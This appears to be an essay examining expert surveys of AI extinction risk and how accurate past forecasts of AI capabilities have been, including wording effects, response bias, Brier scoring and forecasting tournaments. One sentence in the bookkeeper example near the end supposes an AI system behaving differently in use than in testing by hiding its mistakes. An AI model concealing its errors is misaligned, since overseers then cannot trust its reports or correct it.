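A few points from the distribution represent the answers better than any average. For the 2024 question about extinction or permanent disempowerment, Hanania, a political commentator, gives the quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25%. This means a quarter of the respondents answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more.

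### How wording moves the answers

The same people also give different answers to what looks like the same question. In the 2024 ESPAI, respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042. For the automation of all occupations, the date was 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). HLMI covers every task, and occupations are made up of tasks, so once HLMI exists, every occupation should already be automated or close to it. Yet the two dates are 56 years apart, and in 2023 the gap was 69 years.

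The researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. The two sets of questions also differ in other ways. Respondents who got the occupations version considered particular jobs first, and only those who got the HLMI version were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of a list of tests that a machine could pass, while "surgeon" makes them think of a person operating on a patient who might die. If so, many respondents had no settled date in mind and formed one partly in response to the question's wording.

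A subtler change in the wording of a question also has a large effect on forecasts. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents for the year by which a milestone would have a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. In 2023, the median respondent asked for a year gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years. Among those asked for a probability, the median was only 30% at 20 years and did not reach 50% until 40 years.

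Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 answers to see how much the published dates depended on choices like these. He pooled the answers about tasks and occupations with equal weight, used medians where earlier analysts had used means, and fitted curves that passed exactly through each respondent's figures. The pooled forecast gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The better-fitting curves barely changed the pooled results. He had to choose between the median and the mean, and has "very low" confidence that the median is better. Averaging the years themselves would not give a usable forecast, because a few respondents gave such large numbers that the mean wait for a 50% chance of automating all occupations was about 784,000 years.

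The date of 2073 is a compromise between the answers to two questions, and few respondents may believe it. Adamczewski concedes that a purist could call expert opinion here undefined. He defends pooling the answers on practical grounds, arguing that people will quote a single date anyway and will choose the earlier one if they can. Of seven academic articles he found that cited either date from the 2023 survey, six gave only the date for tasks and none gave only the date for occupations.

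His other change, showing the range of individual answers, is more clearly an improvement. The middle half of respondents gave full automation by 2048 anywhere from a 1% to a 60% chance. When asked whether machines will be able to do all occupations by 2100, many respondents gave a probability near 0% and many others gave one near 100%, so an average in the middle reflects hardly anyone's view.

Wording can shift estimates of extinction even further. AI Impacts discusses an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which people first read examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their extinction estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. Katja Grace doubts that her respondents' 5% reflects a belief in such tiny odds, because someone who believed the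 chance was one in a million and felt obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1. Researchers who have thought a lot about the subject also give similar or slightly higher odds than the rest. These are good reasons to accept the rough size of the answers, but they can't show that 5% is better founded than 2%.

### A vote share reported as a probability

The wording of a question in LEAP's first wave caused trouble when the answers were reported. The organizers wanted to know whether AI progress up to 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid. No official statistic will settle that, so they asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each description at the end of 2030. On average, the experts predicted 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The first version of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* presented the 23% as the chance that the world would most closely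 match the rapid scenario, rather than as a predicted share of the panel.

A predicted vote share is not the probability that most of the panel will choose that option. One expert might be sure that progress will be moderate but expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. Another might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel would call it rapid, and otherwise expect no votes for rapid. Both would answer 23%, but the first sees no chance that most of the panel will choose rapid, while the second sees a 23% chance.

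Readers pointed this out within days, and the Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording. It now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The correction is right, but the question never measured how likely the experts thought rapid progress was, so the old "23% chance" does not show that they doubt the forecasts of company leaders.

### Objections to the surveys, and the replies

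Critics of ESPAI most often complain about its low response rate. Grace answers that rates like hers are normal. One analysis of 199 surveys found a median of 26%, and implied a rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A normal response rate could still bias the results.

In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a post about the 2023 results, Paul Christiano estimated how much response bias could have affected them. About 40% of respondents had given at least a 10% chance to extinction or something similarly bad. If worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as unworried ones, the true share would be only about 20%, which would still leave thousands of researchers with serious worries. The median was the same among respondents who had barely thought about the subject, which is evidence against a bias that large.

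Some of the known biases run the other way. People who took their first degree in Asia replied at 84% of the usual rate and gave higher odds of disaster than other respondents. Sarma and colleagues also note that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. These people may expect AI to arrive too soon without being especially afraid of it.

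Who is invited to a survey also matters. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face complains that AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She suspects that busy senior people ignore emailed survey invitations, as she did, leaving a more junior sample. Her point about ethics conferences is fair if the aim is to learn what everyone who studies AI thinks, but it matters less for a claim about the people who build it.

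Other critics distrust the sponsor, AI Impacts, because it has received money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible with limited resources and that has increasingly treated AI as a threat to human existence. Grace replies that funding for this work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to respondents, at about $50 each, to reduce bias. She also points out that she has written at length against the case for extinction risk from AI.

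LEAP offers a partial check on this worry, although it shares a funder, Open Philanthropy, with AI Impacts. Of its expert respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited. When the organizers gave that group less weight, the overall results hardly changed. But the early survey waves they checked asked mostly about AI's progress and adoption, so the result is less reassuring about questions on extinction, where the movement's views are more distinctive.

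A sponsor can influence a survey's results by choosing what to ask. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He objected that many of them came from a "doomer" perspective and that some required respondents to assume the arrival of machines that not every researcher expects. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but later regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. AI Impacts did ask half of the respondents about everyday harms such as misinformation before mentioning extinction. That protects against alarming people early in the survey, but it doesn't resolve van Erven's objection, because two people who both put the risk at 10% may be imagining different events, such as an engineered plague and a slow loss of political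 control.

Dietterich also doubts that most respondents perform "a careful risk analysis" before they answer, and Grace doesn't claim that they do. She defends asking for numbers anyway, arguing that every AI policy already relies on a guess about the future, whether a government rushes the technology or restricts it, and that the open guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the hidden guesses of whoever is in charge. This is a persuasive reason to run surveys but a weaker reason to put the results into a calculation, because the results don't show which researchers worked out their figures and which would have preferred to say "I have no idea".

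### Are the people closest to AI less sure of it?

In a study of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie found that more knowledge did not always bring more confidence, although surveys of experts usually assume it does. The engineers who produced the accuracy figures doubted them because they knew how many judgment calls were involved. Officials who relied on the missiles but had not built them trusted the figures, while critics outside the program doubted them. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the line dips in the middle, and MacKenzie called this dip the "certainty trough".

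O'Donovan and colleagues cite this research as a reason to be skeptical of anyone who assesses a technology with a political or financial stake in it. If the same pattern holds for AI, the people who train the models will be less sure where those models lead than the executives, investors and officials who depend on them.

Some public statements about AI express much more certainty than others. In December 2024 Elon Musk put the probability that AI will exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030 at about 100%. Geoffrey Irving, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at roughly half and compares it to a coin toss, the most uncertain answer possible to a yes-or-no question. His remark appears in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on interviews that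 the nonprofit Palisade Research held with current and former laboratory staff. Palisade recruited interviewees through its own contacts, and a disproportionate number came from safety teams. Irving and Musk were also answering different questions, so the contrast between them is suggestive at best.

LEAP compared the central forecasts of computer scientists, industry staff, economists and policy specialists on the same questions and found few differences. This doesn't test MacKenzie's certainty trough, which concerns how wide a range people allow. Only 20 of the 76 industry panelists worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. A proper test would ask model builders, their managers and their investors for ranges on one question and compare the widths.

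Such a test would also have to define in advance who counts as close to the research. Dario Amodei, for example, is a trained researcher who runs a company that sells AI. If an observer can count him as a researcher when he sounds unsure and as one step removed when he sounds confident, no evidence could contradict the theory. For now, the trough is a sensible reason to discount the confidence of people who sell or buy AI. It doesn't show whether the risk is high or low, since a person can be deeply unsure of an estimate near 2% or near 50%.

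### When long discussion fails

Researchers might disagree only because they haven't heard each other's best arguments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, tested this with 22 people who disagreed sharply about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned participants were specialists in the subject, and most of the skeptics were superforecasters. They debated at length and worked together to find questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds.

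By the end, neither side had moved much toward the other, and the median forecast was 20% among the concerned participants and 0.12% among the skeptics. The participants expected that the answer to one of the best questions they found would narrow this gap of about twenty percentage points by only about one point.

The skeptics and the concerned were closer over a longer horizon. The skeptics gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, and the concerned gave 40%. Severe harm included a collapse in population or well-being as well as extinction. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how soon AI could cause harm and how severe that harm could be.

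The study makes it unlikely that the two sides disagreed because they didn't know each other's arguments. They probably started from different assumptions about how quickly the world can change and how much weight to give an argument that no past event has tested. But the organizers picked the participants because they disagreed, so their stubbornness is weak evidence of how a typical group of researchers would behave. Their continued disagreement also doesn't show that the truth lies halfway between them, or that neither side has good reasons. One side may be nearly right, in which case moving to the midpoint would make its forecast worse.

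Three-quarters of the respondents in ESPAI gave 1% or more, so there is some agreement that the danger isn't negligible. Hanania therefore goes a little too far when he concludes from the spread of answers that "the field can't agree on anything". One of his readers argued that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same response, because both are far too high. Many people would accept that argument for 2% and 17% but hesitate to apply it to 0.12% and 20%, especially if the response were to halt a technology that might cure diseases.

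Another of his readers noticed that part of the disagreement may be about what governments will do rather than about AI. Some optimists presumably give low odds because they expect governments to restrict the technology before it becomes dangerous. A government that took those odds as a reason to do nothing would remove the restriction that made them low.

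## How accurate forecasts of AI capabilities have been

Forecasts of AI capabilities can often be checked against what happened, while forecasts of human extinction can't be checked yet. Most recent capability forecasts predicted that advances would come later than they did, in some cases by decades. In the early years of AI research, forecasts usually predicted advances too early.

### Scoring a forecast

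Forecasters usually grade a stated probability with the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − outcome)²

Here p is the probability, and the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a completely confident forecast of the wrong answer scores 1. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, so anyone with a higher average would have done better by doing the same.

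In 2022, experts and superforecasters forecast when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. An AI did so in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the experts had given an 8.6% chance of this happening by then, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Their squared errors are therefore (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84 for the experts and (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95 for the superforecasters.

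Under this formula, forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but reports p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Reporting p = q makes the first term zero, and the second term doesn't depend on p. Superforecasters who believed their 2.3% forecast would therefore have expected to score about 0.02 on average.

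One event can't prove that anyone is badly calibrated, even with a score as bad as 0.95. About one in 43 of the events that a well-calibrated person puts at 2.3% will happen, and this could have been one of them. A single result can only favor one forecast over another. This one somewhat favors the experts, who gave the gold medal 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Judging calibration requires many forecasts, about events that don't all depend on the same thing.

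Poor calibration is occasionally visible before the forecast events happen. In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) examined readers' answers to 30 questions on his website about AI in 2027 and 2030, for which he had requested ranges they were 90% sure of. One question was about the share of human contestants that the best AI would beat in a programming contest. Anyone who was unsure could have answered "0% to 100%", but readers gave ranges so narrow and scattered that at most half can contain the answer, whatever it turns out to be.

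### From too early to too late

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction took forty years to come true. In 1965 he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and two years later Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

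Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to the 1950s. In 2012 they reported that more than a third of the predictions put it 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when they were made. They also found that experts' predictions looked much like amateurs' predictions and like predictions that had already failed. The collection probably makes the field look more optimistic than it was, because people who think human-level AI is centuries away seldom publish a date for it.

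Surveys avoid that problem by asking everyone. ESPAI has asked about specific milestones as well as human-level AI since 2016, and Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, checked its first 32 milestones against events up to 2023. The 2016 respondents did well. They were too optimistic about six milestones and too pessimistic about six others, and their median forecast correctly put an AI that can write a high-school history essay in 2023. Only AI's continued failure to beat the best humans at the video game Angry Birds fell outside their 90% ranges.

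The 2022 survey repeated the questions, and the answers were much less accurate. Nine milestones arrived before the median date, eight of them so early that respondents had given less than a 10% chance of AI reaching them by then. None could have been late when Alexander was writing in 2023, because the earliest median date was 2024. The better evidence of inaccuracy is that respondents thought several milestones were years away when AI had already reached them. A program had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but respondents expected that level of play in 2027. Three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT reached five more milestones that respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

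Alexander suspects that many respondents name a distance from the present that sounds sensible instead of working out a date. If they all named the same distance each time, their forecasts would have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022. The typical forecast moved three years, about half as much. A researcher who always says "in about six years" will be off by about one year in 2016 but five years in 2022 if the milestone arrives in 2023. The respondents were also poor at judging which milestones would come first, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected order and the real one. Their success in 2016 therefore looks more like luck than knowledge.

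The direction of the error also depended on what was being forecast. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) graded forecasts on 69 questions from a contest with cash prizes on the forecasting site Metaculus. Forecasters underestimated scores on benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare AI systems, but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. He found no overall bias across the questions, but he also found little accuracy, because the forecasts scored only slightly better than treating every value in the allowed range as equally likely.

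Nobody can check ESPAI's median date for HLMI until such machines exist, but the changes in it are informative. The date has moved earlier in every round since the first, though by only two years in 2022, to 2059, according to Portfolio. Forecasters who make full use of what they know shouldn't be able to predict which way they will revise a forecast, because they would already have revised it. Three consecutive revisions toward an earlier date are too few to prove anything by themselves. But Sarma and colleagues find the same movement in prediction markets and in models based on computing power, which makes it more likely that forecasters were responding late to events.

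### The tournament of 2022

The Olympiad question came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In the tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants deliberated in four stages, and the organizers rewarded both accuracy and written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Participants last updated their forecasts on October 31, a month before ChatGPT came out.

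By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. Four of these questions were about how well AI would do on particular tests. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual result.

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
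| Mathematical Olympiad, gold level | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four results were independent, the chance of getting all four would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But all four depend heavily on how fast language models improve, so a single misjudgment about that could make all four forecasts wrong. If the results always occurred together or not at all, the chance of all four could be as high as 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The actual chance implied by each group's forecasts is somewhere between these extremes, which is still a bad result for the superforecasters.

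Over all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The median superforecaster's estimate of how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 32 times the true amount, and the median expert's was 60 times. In both AI and climate technology, the experts expected more progress in their own field than the superforecasters did, which helped the AI experts' scores and hurt the climate experts'.

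Individual forecasters in both groups easily beat educated members of the public but did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but it still didn't beat the rule that extends the trend.

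### Newer forecasts, overtaken faster

Many forecasters adjusted their forecasts after seeing ChatGPT and three years of its successors, but not by enough. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares forecasts with eighteen months of results. Todd, who writes about advanced AI, joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, so some of the forecasts he grades are his own.

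Todd predicted that the top score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems whose answers a computer can check, would be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Most of the panel expected lower scores. AI systems reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

The panel's forecasts for difficult programming problems were even less accurate. In a survey that closed on December 20, 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within a few weeks of the survey closing, and Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved,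 and earlier models had together already solved three of them. Progress was therefore less sudden than the jump in the score suggests, but the forecast was still much too low.

A third measure comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Its "80% time horizon" is the length of software task that an AI completes four times out of five, measured by how long a human expert needs. When LEAP asked about it in April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on May 8, before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was about twenty minutes below both medians, with more than seven months of the year left. Todd had predicted six hours, and in October he thought this was on track.

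Todd gives two reasons for his misses, which probably apply to other forecasters too. First, AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. He often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Second, he thought about gains in test scores as points added rather than as doublings. If a system's score doubles from 2% to 4% and keeps doubling, it will reach 8%, 16% and then 32%, but a forecaster who sees only a two-point gain will expect 6% next.

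### The Millennium Prize

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven famous open problems. By the end of 2024 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. In ESPAI in December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers estimated when an AI would solve a problem of this kind, and Todd reports a median of about 2054.

Twenty-one months later, on September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce a point of infinite speed. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof for 88 hours, exchanging almost 5 million messages, at a cost of several million dollars. Another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check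 every step. The agents built on a strategy that two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had spent years developing.

A median forecast of 2054 means a 50% chance by that year, so a respondent who gave it could also have given some chance to 2026. If the chance were the same every year, a median wait of thirty years would imply about a 4% chance in the first 21 months. The median respondent may therefore have been unlucky, in the same sense as the superforecasters with their 2.3%. Bad luck is harder to believe in when the same people's forecasts for other mathematical and programming tests were wrong in the same direction. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the most classical of the seven problems.

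LEAP asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports a median for 2030 of 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters, and an expert median of 60% for 2040. The wording of the question makes it hard to tell whether the 2030 forecast has already proved too low, as other forecasts have.

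In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland says he took "solved" to mean that the Clay Institute has declared the problem solved. The Clay Mathematics Institute (2022) awards a prize only if a solution appeared in a qualifying publication at least two years earlier and mathematicians around the world generally accept it. To count by 2027, a solution would have had to be in print by the end of 2025, so Mayland put the chance at 2%. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. He says finding such a rule is very satisfying for a forecaster because it allows an extreme probability that will improve the Brier score.

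The proofs of 2026 don't change any of this. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that the institute's process is "deliberately unhurried". Infobae's *Instituto Clay valorará si la solución al problema de Navier-Stokes depende* (2026) adds that after the two years, the institute must decide whether a solution deserves detailed consideration and, if so, appoint a committee of at least three people to examine it. The institute took seven years after publication to announce that the Poincaré conjecture had met its conditions.

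On Mayland's reading, LEAP's question could still resolve as "no" in 2030, four years after AI solved the problem. A panelist who said 20% would then get an excellent score of 0.04, but a poor score of 0.64 if the institute acts in time. The forecast therefore depends on both whether AI will solve the problem and whether the institute will act in time. If a panelist thought the institute had an even chance of acting by 2030 on any solution found in time, an answer of 20% would imply a 40% chance that AI solves the problem early enough. For a panelist who never read the rules, the same answer would mean a 20% chance that AI solves the problem. Mayland suspects that the rules lowered the median, but nobody knows how many panelists read them.

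Todd calls his estimate of 7% by December 2027 "woefully off". If he was answering LEAP's question, his forecast will almost certainly score very well because of the two-year rule.

Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) asks when an AI "operating independently" will solve one of the problems and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast is December 2035, from only 17 forecasters. The work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa might matter here, because forecasters could disagree about whether agents were operating independently when people had directed them and invented the strategy they built on. LEAP's question avoids this disagreement by counting AI assistance if five specialists agree that it was original, important and probably indispensable.

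A few people had predicted this. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at the beginning of 2025 that his company might be a year and a half away from solving a Millennium Prize Problem, and later press reports suggested he meant Navier–Stokes. He was right about the timing and apparently about the problem, though a rival solved it first. Todd also credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, with a correct prediction about mathematics in July 2025, which the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

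### Forecasts that were right or too fast

Some people did expect too much, however. The best-known case is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 that describes how AI might develop until it reaches superintelligence at the end of 2027. It contains many specific predictions, and two of its authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), graded those for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each quantity, they calculated the pace of real progress relative to the scenario. A pace of 50% means that progress took twice as long as the scenario predicted.

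Overall, they put the pace at roughly 65%. A preliminary update in July 2026, which used more data, raised that to about 75%. These averages depend on how the predictions are grouped. Averaging over categories gave 58% to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, which they consider a worse indicator.

The least accurate forecast was for SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI systems can fix real software bugs. In the scenario, the best score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score only reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. The forecast for METR's time horizon is hard to grade because the published graph contained an error. Progress ran at 104% of the intended pace but 66% of the pace on the graph.

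In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated programming to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, this would instead happen between late 2027 and the middle of 2029. At 75%, it would happen between roughly August 2027 and the end of 2028. Its authors expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which would make these dates slightly later. Todd describes the scenario as a forecast of the single most likely course of events, which can come earlier than the authors' median date, and they never presented it as their median. Although the forecast was too fast by a third, it was more accurate than most competing forecasts.

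Another group predicted neither too much nor too little progress on most tests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyzes an online survey in which 421 people predicted, around the start of 2025, how AI would do that year. They were mostly junior people in the field who had heard of the survey through a newsletter and social media, and half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030.

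| Test | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |

The survey participants' median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right. Todd, forecasting months later, still expected a score of only 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most LEAP panelists expected. The survey's participants had some help, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24% while the survey was open, but LEAP's panelists also knew about that result.

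### Right inputs, wrong date

The most influential AI forecast of the early 2020s failed for a more instructive reason than general caution. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* estimated when AI would match human intelligence from the amount of computation needed to train it. Cotra took a weighted average of several plausible guesses at that amount, including one based on the human brain, then projected when the growing supply of computation would reach it. The resulting forecast centered on the 2050s.

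The growth part has a simple form:

growth in effective computation = growth in spending × growth in computation per dollar × growth in efficiency of algorithms

Efficiency matters because a better training method gets the same result from fewer calculations. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a later comparison of these inputs with real data from 2020 to 2025. Cotra came close on spending and the price of computation, so she more or less predicted the boom in data centers. She didn't account for companies running each training job for longer. Her large error was on algorithmic efficiency, which she expected to grow by about 30% a year. It actually grew by about 200% a year, or tripled annually.

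Multiplying by 1.3 every year gives an improvement of about 14 times over ten years, while multiplying by 3 gives about 59,000 times, so an error that may look tolerable over one year becomes very large over ten. The error also matters more over time because no company can multiply its spending forever, and once spending levels off, most of the growth has to come from cheaper chips and better algorithms.

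Cotra's figure came mainly from a study of the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program. That amount had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate in her model, reasoning that researchers find it easier to improve on a narrow test than on general intelligence. Later research found the opposite. Simple improvements soon run out on an easy, old task, while many remain on a hard one, and the measured speed of progress can differ tenfold between the two. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

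Human-level AI hasn't arrived, so the date in the 2050s could still be right, but few people now expect it to be. Cotra herself had moved her estimate to 2040 by 2022. A forecast that multiplies several quantities together is only as reliable as the least reliable of them, and readers who checked the parts they knew best, such as chip prices, would have been reassured.

### Who did best

Todd ranks superforecasters and the general public lowest for accuracy, AI experts above them, and the heads of AI companies near the top. The executives were slightly too optimistic. He estimates that when they promised something within six months, expecting it in six to eighteen months would have been a good forecast.

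This is evidence against discounting what executives say because they have something to sell. They also have information that others lack, since they see models months before the public and decide when to release them. Hassabis, for example, knew what his own mathematicians were working on. That information is a good reason to listen to executives about the next year or so, but having it isn't the same as being good at forecasting, and it doesn't extend beyond the systems they can already see.

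A fixed bias can also look like skill. Someone who always expects machines to improve quickly would have been wrong in 1957, like Simon, and right in 2026, like Todd's executives, without having learned anything in between. A skilled forecaster should be able to tell fast changes from slow ones, but there is little evidence that forecasters can. The XPT's climate experts shared the AI experts' optimism and were wrong. The median forecast of the 421 people in the survey for 2025 was close to the truth on most tests, but those who expected HLMI by 2030 did no better than those who expected it later.

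Forecasts can also look more accurate than they were because of selection, since people mostly quote the predictions that came true. If a hundred people each make a bold prediction about mathematics with only a 5% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is over 99%. Schmidt's prediction may be an example, since nobody has published a full list of what he and other executives predicted. Todd's comparison also relies heavily on tests in which AI did spectacularly well, though he notes that he and most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on growth or employment by now. LEAP guards against selection by recording everyone's forecasts in advance, but most of its questions are about years that haven't come yet. Sarma and colleagues count the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

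Extending the current trend has worked best as a forecasting rule. No group in the XPT beat it, and Todd's worst errors came from expecting the trend to slow. But forecasters still have to choose which trend to extend, and the choice between the slow trend before 2024 and the fast one after it explains much of the difference between good and bad forecasts of 2026. A trend in test scores also stops being useful once scores reach 100%.

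In the XPT, the correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their beliefs about catastrophes by 2100 were all close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the least accurate ones. The organizers had hoped that people who forecast the near future well would agree about the distant future, which would have shown governments whose warnings to trust.

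## Why forecasts of outcomes are harder to make and to check

The XPT found no link between near-term accuracy and views of long-run risk, but it had little chance of finding one. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, and many of the questions were about topics such as the price of hydrogen. More answers will come in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has by then affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

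Even a better test might not show that researchers can forecast outcomes. The outcomes of AI depend on how people use it and respond to it, and a forecaster can be excellent at predicting benchmark scores without knowing much about either.

### From what AI can do to what happens

Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts that by 2030 an AI will do everything a bookkeeper does, for less money. To predict the effect on bookkeepers, let alone on society, the forecaster has to get at least five more things right. The first is whether firms will adopt the system, which may mean replacing software they have used for twenty years. The second is whether institutions such as tax offices and courts will let a machine sign off accounts, and who they will decide pays when the accounts are wrong. Third, politicians may protect the jobs, tax the machines or subsidize them. Fourth, the system may behave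 differently in use than it did in testing, perhaps by hiding its mistakes. Fifth, people adapt: bookkeepers retrain, clients order more reports once reports are cheap, and fraudsters get the same tools.

If the forecaster has an 80% chance of being right at each of the five steps, and the steps are independent, the chance of being right about all of them is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

A forecaster who is 80% confident about each of five steps still has about a two-in-three chance of being wrong about at least one. At 90% confidence per step, the chance of being right about all five is only 59%.

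The steps are probably not independent, since someone who understands politics well may also understand institutions well. The chance that the whole chain is right could be anywhere from zero, if no two of the five judgments ever fail together, to 80%, if they are always right or wrong together. The 33% only illustrates how doubt adds up.

Multiplying the probabilities of a forecast's steps gives the chance that the forecaster's whole account is right, which is different from the chance of the outcome, because the outcome may come about in other ways. Bookkeepers, for example, could lose their jobs by a route the forecaster never thought of. Similarly, a critic who takes a five-step story of how AI destroys humanity and multiplies the steps down to a small number has not shown that the danger is small. Confident optimism also depends on several conditions, since AI will turn out well only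 if companies, governments and the systems themselves all behave tolerably for a long time.

### The radiologists

In 2016 Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, would outperform them within five years, though he then added that it "might be 10 years", according to The New Republic. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that Bengio was on stage at the time and that nobody objected. Deep learning had recently become known for recognizing images, and radiologists interpret X-rays and other scans, so the argument seemed compelling.

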